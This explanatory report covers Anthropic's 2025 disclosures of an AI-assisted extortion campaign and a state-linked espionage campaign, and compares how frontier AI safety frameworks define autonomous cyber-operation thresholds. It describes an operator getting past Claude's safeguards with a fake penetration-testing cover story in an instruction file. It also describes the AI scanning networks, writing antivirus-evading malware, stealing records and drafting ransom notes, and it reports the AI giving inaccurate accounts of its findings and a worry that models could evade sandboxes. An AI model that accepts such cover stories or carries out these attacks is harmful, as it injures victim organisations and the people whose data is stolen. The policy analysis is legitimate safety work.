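# The AI-Orchestrated Hacking and Extortion Campaigns of 2025 and the Autonomy Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks

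## The two campaigns and the question they raise

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed two hacking operations in which the intruders had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to do much of the hacking. In one, a criminal stole data and demanded ransoms. In the other, spies whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state targeted companies and government agencies. Since 2023, AI developers have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. For hacking, some of those levels depend on whether a model can carry out a cyber operation from beginning to end. It is disputed whether the 2025 operations showed that a model could already do this.

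Anthropic disclosed the extortion campaign in August 2025 in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A cybercriminal, whom the company tracks as GTG-2002, used Claude Code to break into networks and copy sensitive records. According to Anthropic, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, in government, healthcare, the emergency services and religious life. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them, as ransomware gangs traditionally do, and occasionally demanded more than $500,000.

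Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company had detected the operation in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, which aimed at roughly 30 targets: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The argument began over its estimate that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement of the same title, the company wrote that people were needed at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign.

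### AI agents and the stages of an intrusion

An AI agent uses the same sort of model as a chatbot that answers questions, but it also has tools and a goal. It issues a command, uses the output to choose the next one, and repeats this until the job is finished or a person has to step in. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang use the word "agent" only for systems in which the model itself directs this process. They call a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the order of the steps beforehand.

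In the espionage campaign, the spies ran the model inside an attack framework, software they built to split up the tasks, connect the tools and track progress. Within a task, Claude Code mostly chose its own steps. So a heavily automated operation is not quite the same as an autonomous model, because some of the automation may be in code that people wrote.

Claude Code is an agent for programmers. It runs in a terminal, a text window for giving a computer commands, and can read, write and run code. These abilities can also be used for hacking, since a terminal that can run a software test can also run a network scanner. The spies relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools, which they linked to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software.

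Intrusions tend to go through the same stages, whoever is behind them. The attackers survey the target for machines and weaknesses, then use one of the weaknesses to get in. They move through the network, often with passwords stolen along the way, until they find valuable data, and copy it out. Finally, they use the data, which a spy does by reading it and an extortionist does by sending a demand. An end-to-end operation covers all these stages, though developers differ on how much human involvement the term allows.

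MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the standard names security specialists use for the methods at each stage of an attack. Its entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists some two dozen techniques for the espionage campaign. The entry is a useful overview of those techniques, but it does not independently confirm what happened, because its account comes from Anthropic's report.

In both campaigns, the attackers had the model working inside victims' networks. Most people who misuse AI for hacking do not take it that far into an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 percent had used Claude to develop attack tools and other capabilities, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move through a network after getting in. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic,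 picked accounts for which they had enough detail, so the percentages don't describe all misuse, but they give some idea of how unusual the two campaigns were.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. (It is unrelated to an attack framework.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies first published these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to do so.

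Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity, called High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient. A model can reach High by automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets, meaning systems with serious security measures in place.

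OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing in Anthropic's accounts of the two campaigns suggests harm near that scale. A threshold could still have been relevant, because OpenAI's thresholds describe things a system might be able to do, or help someone do, that would make such harm more likely, even if the harm has not occurred.

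Developers run pre-deployment tests, which evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities before release. Many also test during training and after release. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* traces how quickly the cyber tests have had to change. They began as multiple-choice questions about security, then became "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden token, and then cyber ranges, which are practice networks where the model attempts a long attack by itself. Even a good range differs from a real attack, in which attackers use other tools, work in messier environments and face live defenders.

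Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold for Claude to cross during the 2025 campaigns. Its policy at the end of that year listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, and left the threshold and matching safeguards to a later version. Anyone assessing whether Claude crossed a cyber threshold therefore has to use another company's.

### What a developer can see

Anthropic's two disclosures are threat-intelligence reports, a genre older than AI in which a company describes attackers it has encountered. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team behind them looks for abuse of Claude, works out what the users were doing and, where it can, identifies them. It then bans the accounts and shares some of its findings with governments, partners and the public.

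Its main material is the log of what users asked Claude to do and what Claude did. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* ranks such logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI. For example, the logs of the espionage campaign indicated that the group worked mostly from nine to six and took weekends off, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which draws on an interview with Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat-intelligence team.

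But Anthropic acknowledges that its logs cover only the use of Claude. They don't record any work the attackers did by hand or with another company's model, or any meeting where they chose targets. A developer has no logs to examine when an attacker runs a freely downloadable model on their own machines, and if an attacker divides the work among several companies' models, each company sees only part of the attack.

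Almost as little is publicly known about the victims' side. A developer can see what the attackers' tools sent back to the model and how the model interpreted it, but in the espionage campaign Claude's accounts were unreliable. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented publicly available information as a discovery. Establishing what happened inside a network requires examining that network, and the evidence belongs to the victim and any firm the victim hires. Anthropic notified affected organisations and validated some of the intrusions. It did not publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others check for and confirm an attack, but Klein told CyberScoop that the company shared them privately.

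Investigators occasionally recover evidence from an attacker's own systems. In a separate case, the security company Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private servers and recovered the standing instructions and project files for Claude Code. No comparable evidence from the espionage campaign has been made public.

Developers own the logs and choose what to publish from them and when. This could bias the public picture of misuse in either direction, since a company may want to show how powerful its model is but may also want to keep quiet about how much damage people did with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable and novel that the company's team has found, not typical misuse. The same caution seems sensible for the 2025 reports.

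### A capability and an incident

Developers assess a model before release against capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, whereas threat-intelligence reports describe what particular people did with a model after release. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about 2025 depends on keeping them separate.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this threshold judgement on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and did not need to wait for an attack that used Astra. The approach depends on being able to judge a model before it causes harm. A footnote in the *Preparedness Framework* states that some safeguards may have to come before a new kind of harm has ever occurred.

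Inferring a model's abilities from an attack is harder. A successful attack proves that the model could do what it did with those tools, that attack framework and that much human help. It does not show how the model would have performed against stronger defences, or without skilled people to set it up, and thresholds often depend on these conditions. It also reveals little about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a model than with the tools available without it, because there is no matching attack without the model to compare it with.

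A year without known incidents also doesn't prove that a model is harmless. Its safeguards may have held, nobody competent may have tried to misuse it, or someone may have done so unnoticed. Tests and incidents have opposite weaknesses as evidence. A developer can watch every step of a test, but the target is artificial. The 2025 campaigns had real targets, and Anthropic saw only one side of what happened to them.

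### What is in dispute

Anthropic says the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign. It gave no percentage for the extortion campaign, and later described the people in that operation as still very much in the loop. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the November report described off-the-shelf techniques and gave defenders nothing to act on. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders still did not know how often people had to intervene. Klein described the AI's role more modestly than the 80 to 90 percent figure might suggest. People built the attack framework, which he called the hardest part of the system, and he told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic".

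Whether either campaign met any safety framework's definition depends heavily on how approval points are treated. These are the moments when the AI waits for a human to authorise the next stage. If they disqualify an operation, neither the espionage campaign nor the extortion campaign, which had its operator in the loop, meets the definition. If an operation counts as automated when the AI does nearly everything between approvals, the espionage campaign is a serious candidate, provided that its victims were hardened targets. Anthropic published very little about that. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in early 2026, applied a strict standard, stating that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported," as quoted by TechInformed.

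One view is that autonomy thresholds are still sound but the tests need to improve, for instance by giving the model the kind of attack framework that the spies built. Another is that incidents should count as evidence, so that real-world misuse triggers a reassessment of a model already on sale. Some of the evidence also suggests that autonomy may be the wrong thing to measure. Klein thought the espionage campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, and an operator who can do the work of ten is dangerous whether or not he approves each stage. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the spies' way of working had spread to every class of attacker its team investigated, with people still choosing the targets and reviewing what the AI took.

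## What safety frameworks count as an end-to-end cyber operation

In 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each had a cyber threshold that mentioned end-to-end attacks. OpenAI's covered attacks on organisations with reasonable defences, Meta's covered those with very good defences, and Google DeepMind's covered those with weak defences. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind had dropped the phrase "end-to-end", Meta had moved it from its threshold's definition to its tests, and only OpenAI still used it to define a threshold.

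The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member company has a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for these threats can be challenging.

### OpenAI's High threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was in force when Anthropic disclosed the two campaigns. It rates a model High if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is anything that keeps attackers from expanding their existing operations, such as a shortage of skilled people. A model can remove one by "automating" end-to-end attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It can also do so by automatically finding "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" and exploiting them. Either is enough, so a model that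 finds and exploits useful flaws but can't find its way through a large network could still be High. The framework introduces these two with the word "including", so there may be other ways to qualify.

OpenAI associates its High threshold with the danger that automation could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by multiplying existing attacks. A model that attacked hundreds of companies at once would fit that description well, even if it used only familiar techniques. The off-the-shelf techniques that Kevin Beaumont saw in the espionage campaign would therefore not keep a model below High.

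The word "automating" matters much more, and OpenAI does not define it, so it is unclear whether an operation still meets the High threshold if a human has to approve some steps. The wording suggests it does. OpenAI included the phrase "without human intervention" in the Critical threshold but not in High. It also has a separate category for models that attack without human direction, which would be nearly redundant if High already required that. But this is an inference from word choice in a company policy, and OpenAI has never said how many approvals would be too many.

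"Reasonably hardened" is even vaguer. OpenAI doesn't list the defences a target must have or give an example of a target that qualifies. The bar is presumably lower than in the Critical threshold, which uses "hardened" without the adverb. The term would surely include a bank with its own monitoring team and exclude a parish office with an unpatched server, but most organisations are somewhere in between.

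### OpenAI's Critical threshold

There are also two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is to find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, meaning code that takes advantage of these flaws. The model can use tools, but it must do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and without human intervention.

The other route covers whole attacks and requires the model to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. This comes closest to the popular idea of an autonomous AI hacker. OpenAI does not repeat "without human intervention" for this route, which leaves a small ambiguity about whether a model qualifies if a person approves each stage. That person has arguably supplied more than a goal, though a simple "yes" gives the model no new direction.

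A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers and reuses the Critical wording for the highest. Its examples for that tier include self-directed campaigns and sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention. This suggests that a model that needs regular human approval would fall below the top tier.

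Autonomy alone would not put a model at OpenAI's Critical level, because the strategy also has to be novel. OpenAI's examples of novelty include new zero-days and new methods of command and control (the channels attackers use to direct machines they have taken over). It reasons that such operations are scarce and that defenders cannot predict them. An agent that broke into a well-defended company entirely by itself, but used only published techniques, would probably be rated High rather than Critical.

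### Severe harm, "net new" and long-range autonomy

Both thresholds are meant as warnings of severe harm. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar for what counts as severe, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This definition mainly determines which areas of capability OpenAI tracks. Its other safety measures are meant to deal with lesser harms.

A capability must meet five criteria to become a tracked area. The path to harm must be plausible, evaluators must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm is net new if nobody could cause it using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

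An attack that skilled hackers could already carry out can still count as "net new", because OpenAI treats the scale of the outcome, the type of attacker and the cost as part of the outcome. A break-in that a state agency could have managed in 2021 can be net new if a lone criminal can now do it, or if the agency can now do it fifty times for the same money. The fixed baseline date also keeps each new model from looking less dangerous simply because attackers already have the previous one.

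OpenAI applies this criterion to whole areas, not to individual models. Its High threshold for biology, however, is defined by what a model adds to the tools available in 2021. The cyber threshold specifies no such baseline, although the phrase "removes existing bottlenecks" implies some comparison with what attackers could do before.

OpenAI's framework covers undirected attacks separately, under "Long-range Autonomy". It defines this as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human", including by tricking people where the attack requires it. Long-range Autonomy is a research category, which means OpenAI thinks it could contribute to severe harm but doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking, and it has no threshold. The only listed consequence is that OpenAI must report on its safeguards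 against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, when a model reaches High or Critical capability in any tracked area. The ability closest to what people mean by an autonomous cyberattack therefore does not, by itself, oblige OpenAI to do anything.

OpenAI worries about autonomy partly because a model could threaten the company's own security without any criminal or spy being involved. A model rated High that also had long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and the company could then lose its ability to track any other risk.

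### OpenAI's December paraphrase

On 10 December 2025, four weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, OpenAI described High differently. According to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a model is High if it can write working zero-day exploits that operate remotely, even when the target is well defended. It is also High if it can "meaningfully assist" people with complex and stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial facilities that are meant to have real-world effects.

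A threshold that says "assist" is much easier to meet than one that says "automate". A person can run the whole operation, approve every step and type half the commands, and the model may still have assisted meaningfully. The argument about approval points is therefore largely irrelevant under this wording.

In other respects the December version is stricter. The intrusion has to be complex and stealthy, whereas the April wording would cover a noisy attack that used ordinary methods against a reasonably hardened target. For vulnerabilities, the December wording requires zero-days, while the April wording would also seem to cover known flaws that victims have not yet patched. An agent that clumsily but automatically worked through a list of mid-sized companies could therefore be High under the April version but not the December one. The reverse could be true of a model that helped an expert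 team quietly intrude into a power company.

OpenAI presented the new wording as an explanation of the threshold, not an amendment, and did not mention Anthropic's report. There is no evidence that the espionage campaign prompted the new wording. The formal text from April did not change. OpenAI uses the April wording for the middle tier of its governance framework, adding that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations".

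The lowest tier in OpenAI's framework includes models that give material technical help to live operations using known methods. One of its examples is coordinated campaigns that affect several organisations, so attackers can use a model in a real campaign against many victims without the model necessarily counting as High.

OpenAI restated the Critical threshold in August 2026 without changing its substance. Later that month, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to reflect more capable models and the environments they operate in.

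### Google DeepMind's vanished autonomy level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, originally had two cyber thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". A model reached "cyber autonomy level 1" if it was "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Opportunistic attackers choose whichever victims are easiest. Google reasoned that people with little expertise could already attack such organisations, but that automation would make the attacks far cheaper and allow them at scale. The other level, "cyber enablement", covered models that amateurs could use to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure.

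Google DeepMind rewrote both levels in February 2025. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model reached the autonomy level if attackers could use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on organisations with limited security. The new version gave full automation as an example of how this might happen. Under the 2024 wording, one could argue that an attack was not fully automated if the attacker had to approve a few steps. Under the 2025 wording, those approvals would matter only if they cost enough to cancel the savings.

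The enablement level became an "uplift" level with a numerical threshold. A model reached it by helping significantly with high-impact attacks and reducing the overall cost or resources they required by a factor of ten or more.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, dropped both the autonomy level and the number. It has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. It gave no reason in the document for removing the autonomy level. Anthropic's public disclosure of the espionage campaign cannot have been the cause, because it came seven weeks later.

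Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April 2026, kept the same wording. It added a lower set of thresholds for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misaligned models, but not cyberattacks. A model that automated crime against poorly defended organisations would have met the 2024 description. Since September 2025, such a model has counted only if the total expected harm is severe, and Google does not quantify "severe".

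There is a decent case for the change to a threshold based on damage. People worry about automated hacking because of the damage it can do, and adding a human who clicks "approve" does not get around such a threshold. But expected damage is harder to test than autonomy. An evaluator can observe whether a model completes an attack without help, whereas expected damage depends on how many criminals would use the model, whom they would target and how quickly defenders would adapt.

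### Meta's network-compromise outcome

Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards to the model. The first cyber outcome in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (February 2025) was the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice. Unlike OpenAI, Meta gave examples of such protection: fully patched software and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

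Of the 2025 definitions, Meta's came closest to describing an extortion operation. In its accompanying scenario, the AI automated the whole attack, from breaking in to copying out data, in order to hold a company to ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property. The attack also had to cost significantly less than equivalent services on the black market, or take only a short time. Meta's phrase "complete end to end automation" leaves less room for human approval during the attack than OpenAI's "automating".

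A model reached Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. This condition is hard to meet when similar models are available, because an attacker could use a competitor's model instead. A model that gave significant uplift without uniquely enabling the scenario was rated "high".

Meta rewrote the framework in April 2026, as *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced. The corresponding outcome in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a model that substantially lowers the barrier to, or the cost of, a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The earlier version required the AI to do everything, against a victim with excellent security. Now the AI only has to contribute substantially, and the victim only needs the security practices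 typical of its kind. Another outcome, originally about fraud and scams, now also names extortion. Meta also excluded general-purpose AI from the existing tools that serve as the baseline for its "net new" criterion.

Meta's tests still include end-to-end intrusion. Meta begins with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the success rate is below 75 percent in every category, Meta considers the model "moderate or lower" and can stop testing. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and tests it on realistic networks with several machines and standard defences. A model would confirm the high rating, for example, by completing at least one attack on such a network from beginning to end, within ten attempts, without setting off an alert.

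That is the most concrete account of an end-to-end operation in any of these frameworks. It specifies the kind of network, the number of attempts and the defences the attack must evade. It also requires the intrusion to go undetected, which OpenAI's April wording does not.

### Anthropic's open entry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) set binding thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Cyber operations were the only entry on its separate list of capabilities to investigate.

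The entry described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and orchestrating extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. "Enhance or automate" would cover a model that worked under close human direction, so the dispute about the 80 to 90 percent figure would have mattered less if Anthropic had turned this description into a threshold. Whether the attacks were "destructive" might have mattered more, since espionage operations generally try to avoid causing damage.

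Anthropic said that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, partly because defenders can use the same capabilities. In the meantime, it committed to consulting experts, testing models before or after release, and considering giving some users access earlier than others. However, no test result would have required it to add safeguards.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for producing known and novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in key fields. None of these is a threshold for hacking. Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It handles legal definitions such as California's in separate compliance documents.

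### The software around the model

Some of the automation in the espionage campaign was in the attack framework rather than in Claude. Capability thresholds are about models, but companies generally count what a model can do with suitable software around it, which developers call scaffolding.

In 2024, Google defined a model's capabilities to include those that come from any reasonably foreseeable scaffolding. OpenAI uses the term "tool-augmented model" in its Critical threshold. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolding may appear later. Meta tests models with the tools that an attacker might use, and may also examine what happens when someone splits a task among several models.

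None of these safety frameworks disqualifies an operation because people built the attack software, but none specifies how much human building would be too much. If a team of experts needs months to write software that settles every difficult decision in advance, the model has contributed little, even though the finished system runs by itself.

### Catastrophic risk in California law

Under Senate Bill 53, California's law on frontier AI, one of the things that can make a risk "catastrophic" is a model acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The model's conduct must be either a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime, including extortion or theft, if a human did it. The definition therefore includes the kinds of activity in both 2025 campaigns, but only when no person is meaningfully overseeing the model.

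The harm also has to be large. OpenAI gives the scale as more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times smaller than the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's own definition in the *Preparedness Framework*. A campaign of many medium-sized extortions might still not qualify, depending on whether a court treated them as a single incident.

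Much depends on what counts as "meaningful" human intervention or supervision. Someone who reads the stolen files and decides on the ransom has clearly supervised the attack, but someone who approves a list of targets without reading it has intervened only technically. OpenAI's reading of the law puts autonomous extortion and theft under "loss of control", next to models that evade their developers, and puts hacking with AI help under "cyber offense". On that reading, an AI-assisted attack directed by a human still falls under OpenAI's policy, but in a different category from an autonomous one.

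### What crossing a threshold requires

The consequences of meeting these definitions have varied as much as the wording. For models at its High capability level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, security controls to protect the model, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. An internal group of leaders makes a recommendation on whether these measures are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process.

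In practice, the duty to halt development at Critical has not stopped all work. When OpenAI could not rule out that level for its model Astra, it paused the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. By then OpenAI was monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

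Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" meant to trigger before a model reaches the level itself. Once a model reaches the level, Google must prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before external release. Google may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, and how often and how severely people have misused such models. Incidents can therefore affect which safeguards Google needs, even though they are not part of the threshold. For cyber, the 2026 version of the framework raised the recommended protection against model theft to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals.

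Meta has softened the wording of its obligations. In 2025, it labelled its critical level "stop development" and its high level "do not release", although it allowed a model to proceed once mitigations reduced the risk to moderate. In 2026, it relabelled them "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". Meta still cannot release a model at the high level until it has put safeguards in place and checked that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

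SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report certain incidents, but it lets them set the capability thresholds. The law defines catastrophic risk without making that definition a limit on models.

### The definitions compared

| Definition | Autonomy | Target | Novelty | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Automates whole operations, or the finding and exploiting of flaws; silent on approval points | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | Not required | Warning sign for severe harm: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars |
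| OpenAI, High as paraphrased (December 2025) | Meaningful assistance is enough for intrusions | Enterprise or industrial networks; well-defended systems for exploits | Zero-days for exploits; not required for intrusions | Real-world effects, no figure |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | No human intervention for exploits; only a high-level goal for attacks | Hardened | Zero-days or novel strategies | Warning sign for severe harm: thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars |
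| Google, autonomy level (May 2024) | Full automation | Limited security | Not required | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, autonomy level (February 2025) | Full automation is one way to cut costs drastically | Limited security | Not required | No figure |
| Google, uplift level (since September 2025) | Not mentioned | Not specified | Not required | Additional expected harm at "severe scale", no figure |
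| Meta, network compromise (February 2025) | Complete automation | Corporate network with best-practice protection | Not required | Catastrophic outcome, no figure |
| Meta, costly or deadly cyberattack (April 2026) | Substantial contribution; end-to-end intrusion appears in the tests | Security typical for that kind of organisation | Not required | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
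| Anthropic, cyber operations (May 2025; not a threshold) | Enhances or automates attacks | Not specified | New zero-day chains are one example | "Destructive", no figure |
| SB 53, autonomous conduct | No meaningful human oversight | Not specified | Not required | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident, in OpenAI's summary |

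## The extortion campaign and how far it was automated

In August 2025, Anthropic described an AI that had broken into networks, chosen what to steal and worked out how much ransom to demand. In November, the company wrote that people had still been directing the operation. Both descriptions can be largely true, because an AI agent can do the work at every stage of an attack while a person directs it. But Anthropic published too little for outsiders to judge how much direction the operator gave.

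### The operator and the victims

Anthropic's August report describes the operator as a single cybercriminal who did what would normally take a team. Jacob Klein said the campaign appeared to come from one hacker outside the United States, according to NBC News' *A hacker used AI to automate an 'unprecedented' cybercrime spree, Anthropic says*. But Field (2025), in The Verge's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, called the hackers a "cybercrime ring", and Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic’s AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, called them a gang. Both were summarising Anthropic's report, so its account of a single operator is more likely to be right.

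The campaign's dates are less certain. Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations "in just the last month", which The Japan Times (2025) took to mean the month before the report came out. But Anthropic later dated its findings to June, and it had said in August that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, so the month probably ended in June. Klein told NBC News that the campaign had lasted three months. If the 17 organisations are from only one of those months, the total may be higher.

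Anthropic has not said how many of the 17 organisations lost data or how many received an extortion demand. The August report says the campaign "potentially" affected them, while the announcement says the operator "targeted" them. Anthropic told NBC News that they included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. The stolen files contained social security numbers, bank details, patients' medical information and defence documents subject to US export controls.

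The operator demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, according to the detailed part of the report, although its summary says some demands exceeded $500,000. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay, and the penalties increased if they didn't. Backups, the usual remedy for ransomware, would have done little against a threat to publish the files.

### The instruction file

The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and gave it standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. Programmers use these files to give Claude Code preferences that apply in every session. The operator's file contained attack methods and guidance on which targets to prioritise.

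It also contained a cover story that the operator was testing companies' security under official support contracts. In Anthropic's video *Threat Intelligence: How Anthropic stops AI cybercrime* (2025), the company's investigators explained that this role-play got the operator past Claude's safeguards. Companies do hire people to break into their networks and find weaknesses, and those people's requests look much like a criminal's.

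Anthropic called the file "simply a preferential guide" and said Claude still made the decisions. An investigator named Alex said in the video that the file encouraged Claude to use whatever it knew and try everything until it succeeded. In Schluntz and Zhang's terms, Claude was therefore an agent, not part of a workflow.

The operator's advice may have been detailed, though. Anthropic published a simulated version of the file, which includes a seven-step method for dealing with a new network and marks one technique as mandatory. If the real file was similar, Claude had a human plan to work from, even if it could depart from that plan.

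The file also suggests that the operator knew a fair amount about hacking. The investigators said in the video that people can hack this way without technical skills. That may be true of others, but Anthropic called this operator sophisticated. The campaign is better evidence that AI lets capable criminals attack more victims than that it lets beginners hack.

### From the first scan to the ransom note

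Anthropic divides the campaign into five phases and summarises the AI's role in each. It is much less specific about the operator's.

To find targets, Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to connect to an organisation's network from outside. It wrote scripts to collect information about them and sorted the results by country and technology. The operator did not care much who the victims were and, according to the video, went after organisations with a certain type of VPN, either because stolen passwords might be available or because the passwords seemed easy to guess. The operator therefore chose the criterion, and Claude's scans found organisations that met it.

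Once inside a network, Claude identified the most important servers and extracted passwords that gave access to more of it. Anthropic describes this as "direct operational support" and says Claude gave real-time guidance on how to gain more privileges and reach other machines. That wording is consistent with a human operator working alongside Claude.

It is less clear whether the operator or Claude first broke into the victims' networks. In November, Anthropic wrote that the operator had begun with compromised VPNs, and in one of Anthropic's simulated examples, Claude breaks in using access details that the operator supplied. According to the August report, however, Claude found vulnerable VPNs and attacked passwords. Perhaps the operator already had access to some victims' networks and Claude found a way into others. In the first group, Claude's part of the attack would have started after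 the break-in.

Claude wrote malware and disguised it from antivirus software. When the first attempts failed, it came up with other methods. The operator asked for some of the malware to look like legitimate Microsoft software. Anthropic does not say whether the operator or Claude noticed that the earlier versions had failed, which would help show how closely the operator was following the work.

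**Stealing data.** Claude searched the networks, copied out files and organised thousands of individual records to make them easier to profit from. Alex gave the example of a church, where Claude looked for the computers of administrators and financial staff and found information about members and donors. The operator "would gently nudge Claude in certain ways", but Claude was "on keyboard".

After Claude collected the data, the operator asked it to analyse the files and devise an extortion scheme. For the church, Claude suggested threatening to reveal who the donors were and how much they gave. For other victims, it estimated the data's black-market value, used their finances to set a ransom, and wrote a note citing their own figures and the regulations they might have broken. The notes appeared on victims' computers at startup.

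Claude also drew up "profit plans" with several ways to make money from the same theft, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals or extorting the people named in it. Anthropic does not say who chose between these options or who dealt with victims that replied.

Claude then moved on to the next target. In the video, the investigators cited this as a sign of how much it did by itself, but added that it had needed "some gentle steering" to finish with the previous victim. In one of Anthropic's simulated examples, the operator's instructions include moving on to the next victim.

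### Help, execution and decisions

Anthropic called Claude both a "technical consultant", which explains to a person how to carry out an attack, and an "active operator", which issues the commands itself. In either role, the AI or the person could be making the decisions, since a person can follow all of a consultant's advice or dictate every command an operator runs.

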